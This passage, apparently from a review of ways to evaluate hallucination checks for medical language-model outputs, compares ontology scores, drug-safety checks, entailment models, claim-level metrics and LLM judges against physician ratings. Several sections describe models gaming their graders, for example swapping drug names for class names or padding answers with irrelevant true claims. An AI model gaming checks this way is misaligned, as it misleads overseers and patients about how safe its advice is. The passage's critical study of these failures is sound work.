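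A better method is to compare concepts together with their details. If the source contains "aspirin, 75 mg" and "chest pain, absent", and the output contains "aspirin, 750 mg" and "chest pain, present", neither output item matches the source and the hallucination score is 1. RadGraph, a system for radiology reports, partly does this by labelling findings as present, absent or uncertain and linking them to body parts. However, the program can extract each added detail wrongly, and it has to recognise that "0.075 g" and "75 mg" are the same dose. RxNorm's entries for tablet strengths aren't enough to check a dose, since a patient who takes ten 75 mg tablets takes 750 mg.

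### Why true words can count as hallucinations

Mehenni and Zouaq calculated the hallucination score for summaries of 400 hospital admissions. With an ordinary prompt, the small model Phi-3 scored 45.7%, meaning that, according to the concept-linking program, nearly half the concepts in its summaries did not appear in the patients' notes. Their own method, which uses SNOMED CT to guide the model's choice of words, lowered the score to 38.0%. For a second model, Zephyr, the score fell only slightly, from 45.4% to 43.8%.

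These figures are too high to read as the share of false statements. A summary may name a condition that the notes only imply, or the program may miss a term in the notes and find it in the summary. Mehenni and Zouaq therefore also calculated an adjusted score, in which *R* is the set of concepts in the hospital's own summary of the admission:

adjusted hallucination score = |*S* − (*N* ∪ *R*)| / |*S*|

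A concept now counts as hallucinated only if it is in neither the notes nor the hospital's summary. Phi-3's score with the ordinary prompt fell from 45.7% to 38.7%, so roughly 15% of the apparent hallucinations also appeared in the hospital's summary. The adjustment makes the score depend on a reference answer again. Nobody checked how many of the remaining 38.7% were errors.

The problem is worse in a study from chemical engineering, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Ontologies with Large Language Models for Enhanced Control Systems*. They trained a language model to answer questions about the US Food and Drug Administration's manual for inspectors, and scored it with COPE, an ontology of process equipment. They calculated precision, recall and F1 by comparing the ontology entries in each answer with those in a reference answer. Their hallucination rate needs no reference:

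hallucination rate = 1 − average of (nouns with a node in the ontology / all nouns in the answer)

This formula counts an ordinary noun as a hallucination if the ontology has no entry for it, even in a true sentence. An equipment ontology is unlikely to cover all the nouns in a manual about inspections, forms and samples. The rate was 0.91 for a model trained on plain text and 0.70 for one trained with ontology labels, but the second figure does not mean that 70% of what that model wrote was invented. Su and colleagues could have calculated the rate for the reference answers, which would show how much of it is due to gaps in the ontology's vocabulary.

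The labels also help explain the improvement. The second model learned to end answers with a tag such as "[COPE: Inspection_Notification]", and the metrics reward ontology terms. The share of answers with at least one tag rose from 6% to 22%, which Su and colleagues present as a gain in traceability. But ontology precision was only 0.38, so most entries the model produced did not match the reference.

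### Hard and soft checks in drug safety

A narrower check can be more useful than a general score. Drug companies have to collect reports of suspected side effects. Hakim and colleagues, several of whom worked for the drug company GSK, trained a language model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives. The model's BLEU score was 0.39, which the researchers associate with relatively high-quality translation. But drug safety experts reviewed 210 of the narratives and found errors in drug names in 59%, adverse events in 66%, and dates or times in 60%.

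The researchers regarded a wrong drug name as a "never event", an error so serious and preventable that it should never happen. To stop such errors, they built a hard check, which gives a yes-or-no result. It looks up the drug names from both texts in GSK's drug dictionary, which also matches brand names to generic names. If a drug appears in only one text, the check stops the report, so it catches missing drugs as well as invented ones.

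In a random sample of 20 reports, the check flagged every drug name that the experts had marked as invented. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the sample had contained 20 invented names, finding all of them would be consistent with a long-run miss rate of up to 14%.

The check has known gaps. The program doesn't recognize a misspelled drug name because it isn't in the dictionary, so it misses the error if the same drug is also spelled correctly elsewhere in the narrative. It would also pass a narrative in which the drug suspected of causing the reaction was swapped with another drug the patient was taking, because both names would still be there.

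The same method worked less well for adverse events, which the program looked up in MedDRA. It failed to match many of them even in the existing human translations. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because adverse event names contain more ordinary words, which translators can translate in several ways. If a hard check stopped this many acceptable reports, reviewers would still have to do much of the work it was meant to save them.

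They also tested two soft checks, which give a degree of suspicion and don't use an ontology. One measures how far a document is from known side-effect reports, to keep unsuitable documents out of the system. It separated 25 unrelated or fake documents from real reports with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. The other measures the model's uncertainty about each word it generates. On average, uncertainty was higher in the narratives that experts judged accurate, so checking the most uncertain narratives first would have sent reviewers to the better ones.

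### A rule checker as a second opinion

Abdullah and colleagues used drug rules to test a model that they had trained to avoid unsafe advice. During training, a neural network scored the model's answers against a large graph of medical knowledge, and the model learned to prefer the answers with higher scores. The same network then graded the finished model, by calculating the share of its answers that scored above 0.85. A model can learn to please such a grader without becoming safer, so the researchers added a second score from a rule checker based on DrugBank:

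rule-engine safety score = answers that trigger no alert / all answers

The checker raises an alert if an answer contains a listed contraindication or breaks a fixed limit on a body value. The researchers applied both scores to 14 systems on 500 invented clinical scenarios. These are five of the results:

| System | Learned score | Rule checker |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, trained on human preferences | 69.5% | 65.2% |
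| GPT-4 with five examples | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Model that regenerates answers after an alert | 76.1% | 82.4% |
| Model that corrects answers using the alert | 79.4% | 83.7% |
| New model after five rounds of training | 90.8% | 86.4% |

The new model came first on both scores. Abdullah and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the two scores and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, and say the ranking of the systems is preserved. The correlation across the 14 published pairs of scores is 0.94, which is still high, but some systems change rank. The model that regenerates answers moves from seventh on the learned score to third on the rule checker, and the model that corrects answers moves from fourth to second.

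These are the only two systems that used the rule checker to improve their answers and the only two that scored higher on it than on the learned score. For the other 12, the two scores have a correlation above 0.99, and the rule checker's score is on average 3.7 points lower. Based on that pattern, the two systems scored 8 to 10 points higher on the rule checker than expected. Part of this difference may reflect real improvement, since they probably do make fewer of the errors on the checker's list. But there is little evidence in the learned score that they became safer in other ways.

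About one answer in six still failed the same check after the model had up to three attempts to respond to the checker's alerts, so repair can't be relied on to fix every error the checker flags.

The two scores are also not fully independent. They share no trained parameters, as Abdullah and colleagues point out, but the graph behind the learned score includes data from DrugBank. If an interaction is missing from DrugBank, both scores may miss it.

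### Checking keywords instead of concepts

The Keyword-Prioritized Correction Score (KPCS), which Ma and colleagues proposed along with MedGuards, gives extra weight to the words that matter most in a correction. It uses no ontology; annotators mark those words in the reference, such as the diagnosis or drug the correction has to contain.

*K* = keywords found in the correction / keywords in the reference

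*M* = (ROUGE-1 + BERTScore + BLEURT) / 3

KPCS = *α* × *K* + (1 − *α*) × *M*

Ma and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, so the keywords count for half. This changes the ranking of the six models they tested on MEDEC without MedGuards:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | KPCS |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 0.596 (1st) | 0.219 (4th) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.562 (2nd) | 0.257 (3rd) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.397 (3rd) | 0.360 (2nd) |
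| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.379 (4th) | 0.370 (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.339 (5th) | 0.127 (6th) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.300 (6th) | 0.210 (5th) |

Doubao's KPCS is too low to be explained only by sentences that resemble the reference but lack the crucial term. Its average for the three similarity metrics is 0.613, so its KPCS should be at least half of that, 0.306, even if it never produced a keyword. The published scores for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are also below their minimums. The whole score, and not only *K*, may drop to zero when a correction contains no keywords, or the metrics may treat notes without errors differently.

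There is another sign of a calculation error. Under the formula, KPCS must change linearly with *α*, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with MedGuards it rises from 0.370 to 0.385 and then falls to 0.294 as *α* increases.

KPCS also requires an exact match. "S. mansoni infection probably explains the presentation" does not contain the keyword "Schistosoma mansoni", so *K* is 0 for this correct answer, just as it is for "hepatitis A". KPCS can then score the correct answer higher only if the similarity metrics already do. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching can miss equivalent expressions, and suggest using medical ontologies to handle synonyms.

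### Wrong links, gaps and old editions

Linking terms in a text to concepts in the ontology is a common source of error because medical abbreviations are ambiguous. As Abdullah and colleagues point out, "ASA" can mean aspirin or the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of patient fitness. If a program chooses the wrong concept, every later step checks a different statement from the one in the text.

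The system's developers deliberately added such errors to measure their effect. Linking 10% of terms to a neighbouring concept lowered the final model's learned score from 90.8% to 87.1%. The score fell slightly further, to 86.4%, when the program overlooked 10% of negations, for example by reading "denies metformin use" as meaning that the patient takes metformin. Deleting a random 10% of the graph's relations lowered the score by only 2.2 points, but deleting the 10% that described the most severe interactions lowered it by 4.7. A nearly complete ontology can therefore still lack the entries that matter most for safety.

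Gaps in an ontology affect different scores in opposite ways. If the ontology has no entry for a new drug, a program that compares sets of concepts ignores the name, so a model could invent a prescription for that drug without raising the hallucination score. The chemical-engineering formula would count the same name as a hallucination even if it were correct. A rule checker raises no alert about a drug it has no rules for, so the answer passes as safe.

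Missing knowledge caused 84 of the 332 errors in Abdullah and colleagues' training and validation scenarios, more than any other single cause. Two thirds of those 84 errors were in cancer care, where treatments change within months. Their graph is a fixed copy of its sources, so it also goes out of date as regulators approve new drugs and publish new warnings. Evaluators should state which edition of the ontology they used, just as they should for a guideline.

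Even an up-to-date ontology entry may be too simple. A potassium level of 5.0 can mean something different in a dehydrated patient than in a patient with too much fluid, but a fixed rule treats both cases alike.

### When one ontology corrects and grades

If the same ontology guides a correction and grades it, the corrector can score well by learning the ontology's limits. Abdullah and colleagues warn that a model may replace a drug's name with the name of its class, or add a cautious condition while keeping the unsafe recommendation. Either change could pass the check without making the advice safer. Mehenni and Zouaq's method could have a milder form of this problem, because the same program finds concepts during writing and scoring, and it misses the same kinds of concepts both times.

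The most thorough example is a system for describing eye images, Wu, Ai and Wu (2026), in *HalluciGuard-eye*. Its knowledge graph holds 47,832 medical concepts and 156,294 relations. The Hierarchical Factuality Score (HFS) combines three measures:

HFS = 0.25 × anatomy + 0.40 × disease signs + 0.35 × recommendations

The anatomy part checks the structures that a description mentions against the image. The second part compares the described disease signs with annotations of the image, using the graph to judge similarity. A recommendation counts as valid if a path of at most three relations in the graph supports the link between the diagnosis and the treatment. The graph also contains "contraindicated for" relations, so finding a path is not enough unless the program also checks what the relations mean.

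The graph is fairly accurate. Reviewers checked 3,000 of its relations and found support for 92.7%. If errors are independent, though, all three relations in a three-step path are correct only about 80% of the time.

The system uses the graph to write its answers, the graph also helps to grade them, and training directly rewards a higher HFS. Without that reward, HFS fell from 81.7 to 78.2. When the researchers hid the relations of rare or recently added concepts, HFS fell to 72.8 and the measured hallucination rate rose from 22.2% to 32.1%. Some of that rise may come from worse answers, and some from true answers whose support in the graph was no longer available to the grader. A second graph from different sources, used only for grading, would help separate the two effects.

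### How well do these scores agree with experts?

Mehenni and Zouaq report no human assessment of their summaries, which they describe as a significant limitation. Su and colleagues compare their metrics with reference answers but not with expert judgements. The drop in hallucination scores in both studies is therefore weak evidence that the text became more accurate.

The other metrics have had some comparison with experts:

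| Metric | Expert evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard check on drug names | 20 reports | Flagged every name that experts marked as invented |
| DrugBank rule checker | 6 systems, 100 answers each | Same ranking as physicians except for one pair |
| KPCS | 4 systems, 20 corrections each | Same ranking as two doctors |
| HFS | 4 systems, 200 answers each | Same ranking as five ophthalmologists |

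Only the first row concerns individual errors. The other rows compare system averages, and a metric can rank systems correctly even if it scores many individual answers wrongly. A good ranking is also fairly easy to achieve with four or six systems of very different quality.

The physicians' hallucination rates ranged from 23.7% for the weakest system to 5.1% for the new model, and Kendall's tau between their ranking of the six systems and the rule checker's is 0.87. The learned score ranks the systems in the same order as the rule checker, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer either. The physicians' figures need some caution, because 5.1% is not a whole number of answers out of 100, or of ratings out of 300 if each of the three raters counts separately.

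Abdullah and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.91 between the learned score and clinicians' judgements of 200 answers. They chose the threshold of 0.85 on those same answers, which makes a high kappa more likely. Their more detailed results don't support the reported figure. In the three deciles with average scores just below the threshold, clinicians judged 64%, 74% and 84% of answers to be safe, although scores below the threshold count as unsafe. Together, the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.4.

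KPCS ranked two models, each with and without MedGuards, in the same order as the doctors did, while ROUGE-1 reversed one pair. The two doctors together gave one system in that pair 58 of a possible 120 points and the other 57, so the advantage of KPCS over ROUGE-1 depends on a single point. Ma and colleagues also justify the weight of 0.5 by its agreement with these same ratings. At a weight of 0.2, KPCS would have reversed the pair too.

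Agreement on the errors a checker covers provides little evidence about errors outside its scope. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026), a physician reviewed 30 clinical answers that had passed a set of fixed safety rules and rated five as potentially harmful, all because of faulty clinical reasoning.

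## Can a checker judge an answer without a reference?

An ontology check covers only the terms and relations that someone entered in advance. Language models can compare whole sentences, including doses, negations and conditions, without a reference answer. But researchers use the term "reference-free" for two different kinds of check. Qi and colleagues reserve it for methods that use no outside evidence and look only at the model's own behaviour, such as whether it repeats the same answer. *ElementCheck* (2026), which compares metrics for long texts, applies the term to a metric that searches for evidence on every claim.

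Suppose an answer puts the threshold for atrial high-rate episodes at 175 beats per minute. A source check fetches the guideline passage, which gives 170, and compares the two. A consistency check runs the same question through the model several more times. If the replies range from 150 to 190, the answer is probably a guess, but if every reply is 175, the check misses the error.

### Why repeating an answer doesn't make it true

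The best-known consistency method, semantic entropy, dates from 2023 and 2024. A program collects several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. With *pᵢ* as the share of answers in group *i*,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If six of ten answers give 170 and four give 175, *H* is 0.67. If all ten give the same number, *H* is 0, whether that number is 170 or 175.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They took wrong answers from four open models, asked each question another 15 times, and called an error "self-consistent" if all the answers meant the same. Semantic entropy detected the other errors well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. On self-consistent errors its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition,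 because self-consistent errors have an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so are rated more likely to be wrong.

More worryingly, in tests of nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. A model that learned a threshold from an old edition of a guideline would probably make a self-consistent error.

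A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated that error too in only 9.6% of cases. Llama is much larger, so part of the difference may be due to broader knowledge. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activations as it processed the answer, and combined it with a classifier for the original model. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in science questions from 0.73 to 0.83. Two models trained on the same outdated page would still agree, so a checker should use a source where one exists.

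### Does the source imply the sentence?

Entailment models are the oldest source checkers still in use. They take two texts and estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the entry "aspirin 75 mg daily" in a patient's record implies "The patient takes aspirin" and contradicts "The patient takes 750 mg of aspirin a day". It neither implies nor contradicts "The patient takes aspirin because of a heart attack".

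Early entailment models worked best on pairs of single sentences, so SummaC (2022) divided both the source and the summary into sentences and scored every pair. If *E*(*i*, *j*) is the estimated probability that source sentence *i* implies summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *n* sentences, then in the simplest version

score = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*i*, *j*)

Each summary sentence gets the score of the source sentence that supports it best, and the program averages these scores. A statement that combines information from two source sentences, such as a dose and an exception, can therefore look unsupported. The average can also hide a dangerous sentence. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the summary still gets 0.86, so the lowest score is more informative than the average in a safety check.

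MiniCheck (2024) trained a small model on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims to check whether a longer passage supports a claim. The model matched GPT-4, then a leading model, at far lower cost. HHEM, a similar small model from Vectara, gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for how well its source supports it. Vectara uses HHEM to publicly rank language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements.

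These models are now mainly useful as a historical measure of what is possible. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the top five places on LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for source checking, belong to "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The benchmark has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source text and a human label. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

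The best published single model, Nimble, scores 79.5%. GauntletScore, a commercial system combining three models, also scores 79.5%, and its developers acknowledge that the two are statistically indistinguishable. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared a decision model with a much larger general-purpose model on 495 of the claims. The decision model scored 73.3% and the larger one 73.8%, up from 73.1% before a change to its prompt. These differences are too small to justify choosing one product over another.

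Scores also differ widely between the datasets included in the average. The leading systems score about 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps in a model's reasoning, but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions in fields such as medicine and law. Very different systems all score close to 60% on ExpertQA, so problems with its labels or attached evidence may partly explain the low scores. Either way, the evidence that these checkers are reliable is weakest on the dataset closest to regulated work.

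Two of the models in GauntletScore each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. At those rates, if 60 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker would catch 40 and miss 20. It would also flag about 103 supported claims, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

Hobbs and Hinson reduced false alarms by counting a contradiction only if two models agreed on it. Compared with the strictest of the three models alone, this accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. These changes nearly cancel out in balanced accuracy, but a hospital may not weigh them equally. Agreement that the source supported a claim was more useful. When two models were both highly confident of this, they were right 98.7% of the time, though this happened for only a fifth of the claims.

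### Splitting long answers into claims

FActScore (2023) popularised scoring long answers by their atomic claims. It reports the share of claims that a knowledge source supports, and was designed for biographies checked against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) extended the method to other topics, using a language model to rewrite vague claims, discard irrelevant ones and run web searches. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and considers neighbouring sentences when extracting them. More recent versions try to reduce the number of searches (FaStFact) or add missing context to claims (VeriFact).

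Splitting answers into claims works fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, but 13 made no sense without their context. An example would be "It should be stopped before surgery" with no drug named. The best size for a claim depends on the verifier, as *CREDENCE* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. An evaluation of corrections should therefore use the same splitter before and after correction, and check that the corrected text hasn't gained claims merely because the splitter cut it more finely.

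Finding evidence is harder. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 claims under three conditions. The model judged 87.3% of them correctly with the right evidence, 81.0% with no evidence, and 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search. On 55 claims about climate science, the differences were much smaller (70.9%, 69.1% and 60.0%). The samples are small and better search programs exist, but bad evidence was worse than none on both sets of claims. A likely reason is that a careful model concludes from irrelevant passages that a claim lacks support. If a checker performs badly, developers should look at the retrieved passages before they replace the model.

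Claim-splitting metrics mostly measure precision, as *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) points out, so an omission costs nothing. SAFE and VeriScore try to fix this by also rewarding the number of supported claims. If *T* is the number of claims, *S* the number supported, and *K* a target that the evaluators choose,

precision = *S* / *T*

recall = min(1, *S* / *K*)

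and F1@*K* is their harmonic mean. An answer with 12 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75. If *K* is 20, its recall is 0.45 and its F1@20 is 0.56. Correcting the three false claims would raise the score to 0.75. Leaving them in and adding 11 true statements about something else would raise it to 0.93.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in practice. They retrained models with five published methods meant to improve accuracy. One method rewarded every supported claim, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. When the researchers excluded irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all models that wrote long answers. Changing the evidence source, *K* or the language model that judged the claims affected the scores more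 than any of the five training methods did.

A target number of claims can't replace a list of required facts when evaluating a drug warning, because a corrector could delete the warning, add a true sentence about the drug's history, and keep the same F1@*K*.

### What should a judge count as an error?

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt to grade another model's output. The prompt can include a source, a reference answer or neither, and it has to define an error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show how much depends on this definition. For an answer *a* and a set of reference answers *R*, they compare two criteria:

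unfaithful(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains any claim that *R* does not support

incorrect(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains any claim that *R* contradicts, or any specific, verifiable claim that is false

Otherwise the value is 0. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", then "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" both fail both criteria. "Paris, on the Seine" is true but goes beyond the reference, so it is unfaithful under the first formula and correct under the second.

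The researchers asked three small open models 300 general-knowledge questions, some of them designed to elicit common misconceptions. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the reference first and outside sources where necessary. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). The first person labelled 401 of the 900 answers as containing an error.

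Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers with two prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support. Under the correctness prompt, a true detail missing from the reference did not count as a hallucination. The table shows kappa with the human labels, averaged over the three answering models, and the total number of errors.

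| Judge | Kappa: faithfulness → correctness prompt | False alarms (of 499) | Missed errors (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
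| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

GPT-5.4 followed the faithfulness prompt almost literally and labelled 86% of answers as hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 largely applied the correctness criterion whichever prompt it received. A researcher who tried only the faithfulness prompt might have concluded that GPT-5.4 was a poor judge and Claude a good one, even though the two are about equally good at judging correctness, which is what the researcher wanted to test.

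Valjakka and colleagues also found that its greater length and decision tree did not fully explain why the correctness prompt worked better. For GPT-5-mini, a version that gave the correctness criterion in a few sentences reached a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the full prompt in the same test. Adding a decision tree to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.31.

Despite the improvement, every judge missed more errors with the correctness prompt, and Llama-3-8B missed 65% of them. The kappas don't reflect this increase. All seven judges had passed a preliminary check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so a few easy examples aren't enough to validate a judge.

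The older methods did worse than the four commercial judges did with the correctness prompt. With thresholds tuned on part of the data, ROUGE-L and BERTScore each had an average kappa of 0.40. An entailment model had a kappa of 0.04 because it labelled 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations. This was predictable because a one-word reference cannot imply a whole sentence. An entailment model has a fairer task when the source is a full guideline passage.

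Medical answers are usually longer than trivia answers, and length made the judges less reliable. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human on 4% to 5% of answers up to 32 tokens long, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Splitting answers into claims might reduce this effect, though the study didn't test that.

Faithfulness is often the right criterion in regulated fields, as Valjakka and colleagues accept for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. A doctor who asks what a guideline recommends doesn't want additions from a model's memory, even true ones. A judge with the correctness prompt also has to decide whether such additions are true. Unless it can look them up, it has to rely on what it learned in training, which is the problem the source was meant to solve. Evaluators should state their chosen criterion in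 the judge's prompt and give the human coders the same instructions.

### Do medical judges agree with physicians?

The most favourable medical evidence comes from *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which covers complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases. Seven language models each answered 25 questions that patients commonly ask. Three specialists rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings agreed closely. GPT-4's answers had the highest average rating, 4.77, so the researchers used them as the reference answers and tested the automatic scores on the other 150 answers.

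ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with the physicians' ratings, and BERTScore 0.41. The LLM judges did better when they had the reference answers, and most did worse without them:

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.51 | 0.18 |

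The article's text gives 0.66 for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o without a reference, which contradicts its table. Whichever figure is right, the two strongest judges did only slightly worse without a reference, and both still beat the similarity metrics. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. GPT-4 cost less than one US cent per answer.

The references were GPT-4's own answers, which gave it an advantage as a judge. The reference-free results are a fairer test, but there the judges had no source and relied entirely on memory. A judge whose scores correlate highly with physicians' scores can still make dangerous mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the ratings into "high accuracy" (4 or 5) and "low accuracy" (1 to 3), GPT-4's correlation with the physicians fell to about 0.5 with or without a reference. It gave high scores to some well-organised answers that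 made false statements about how a disease is inherited.

The physicians gave full marks to one of GPT-4's answers, about whether a disease runs in families. When GPT-4o graded this answer 50 times, it gave the top score 52% of the time, the middle score 14% and the lowest 34%. Most answers got stable scores, so an average over the whole set would not reveal this inconsistency.

A pilot study from Moscow seems to show the opposite. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) had six open models summarise 30 patient records for radiologists. Experts rated the 180 summaries, and BERTScore predicted their ratings better than the LLM judge, Mistral Small 24B. For relevance, the correlation with expert ratings was 0.61 for BERTScore and 0.59 for the judge. But BERTScore used reference summaries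 written by clinicians, while the judge had no references and was a compressed version of a small model.

For hallucinations, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.22, so each score explained only about 5% of the variation in the experts' verdicts, and BERTScore's narrow lead is of no practical use. In one model's summaries, experts found nine hallucinations, while each of the two judges tested found two. The judging caught an invented history of alcohol abuse but missed a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record had 36.6 °C. A corrector must get such small but consequential details right. A simple rule that compares numbers would have caught this error, and GauntletScore includes one.

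### Agreement with people who disagree

Researchers often justify a judge by showing that it agrees with humans as well as humans agree with each other. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, used Gemma 4 31B to judge the explanations that language models gave for their answers to clinical questions. Two of the researchers labelled samples without seeing the judge's verdicts:

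| What they labelled | Human–human kappa | Judge–human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against a written explanation of the case | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claims against a patient's record | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Pairs of claims that might contradict each other | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The judge did at least as well as a second human, but the humans gave the same label to only 64% of the claims (Gwet's AC1 was about 0.5). If the two people made independent mistakes, a judge that was right more often than either could agree with each of them better than they agreed with each other. It could also do so by relying on the same superficial clues as they did. Without a settled set of correct labels, these figures can't show which happened. The annotators also saw only the supplied explanation, so the comparison doesn't cover the judge's verdicts based on passages from medical textbooks.

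This uncertainty makes the study's smaller differences hard to interpret. Jang and colleagues compared a single model with groups of three or more copies of it that debated or revised each other's answers. Collaboration usually improved the final answers, but clearly reduced hallucinations in only 4 of 36 comparisons and clearly increased them in 8. For GPT-5.4-mini, a group lowered the share of unsupported claims from 11.0% to 9.6%, which is a small change when people disagree about a third of the labels.

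The same study also tested correction by giving each model the claims that the judge had flagged and asking it to answer again. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of claims that contradicted the evidence fell from 4.2% to 2.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable improvement on any type of error. The same judge flagged the errors and graded the rewrites, so the experiment shows only that GPT-5.4-mini can produce rewrites that this judge rates as better. An independent check is needed to measure how many of the rewritten claims were true.

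Such checks are still needed with stronger judges. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared leading models with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one set of cases, Claude's scores matched the physicians' 82% of the time, more often than the physicians' scores matched each other (77%). On another, Claude's and GPT-5's scores matched the physicians' only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini's did 68% of the time. No model reached the physicians' level of agreement with each other on all five tasks.

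In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge with access to reference answers agreed with medical experts at a kappa of 0.65. Where they disagreed, the experts tended to focus on clinically relevant errors, while the judge relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference. Giving a judge a reference can therefore bring back some of the faults of ROUGE.

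### Metrics that work in one setting and fail in another

A metric's good result on one dataset is a poor predictor of its result on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of metric on four datasets of dialogue and question answering, with 37 language models. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, had human labels for hallucinations. The table shows how well metrics agreed with those labels on three parts of these two datasets, where random guessing scores about 0.5.

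| Metric | Begin (Wikipedia dialogue) | HaluEval (dialogue) | HaluEval (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Q², which generates questions and compares answers | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combination of five metrics | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

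Although Critic was trained for dialogue, it did well on one collection of dialogues and no better than guessing on another. The combination of metrics had both the best results and the worst. GPT-4 was never the worst and had the highest average, but the averages are only roughly comparable because the researchers used one measure of agreement for Critic and GPT-4 and another for the rest.

The "mirage" comes from datasets in which most answers are hallucinations. On two other parts of Begin, some metrics labelled every answer a hallucination, so their labels largely matched the correct verdicts of better metrics. In clinical text, where most statements are right, a metric that labelled every statement correct would look equally good. The models in this study are old now, but a skewed mix of right and wrong answers can also make results misleading with newer models.

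*MAM-AI* (2026), about a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five candidate judges on 6,853 items for which physicians had decided whether an answer met a certain criterion. The physicians said yes in 77% of cases, so the paper reports agreement separately for the criteria they marked as not met, which exposes a judge that nearly always says yes. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 items. That is impressive, but it is stronger evidence that the judge can find errors if the annotators failed many of those items.

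### Testing a checker locally

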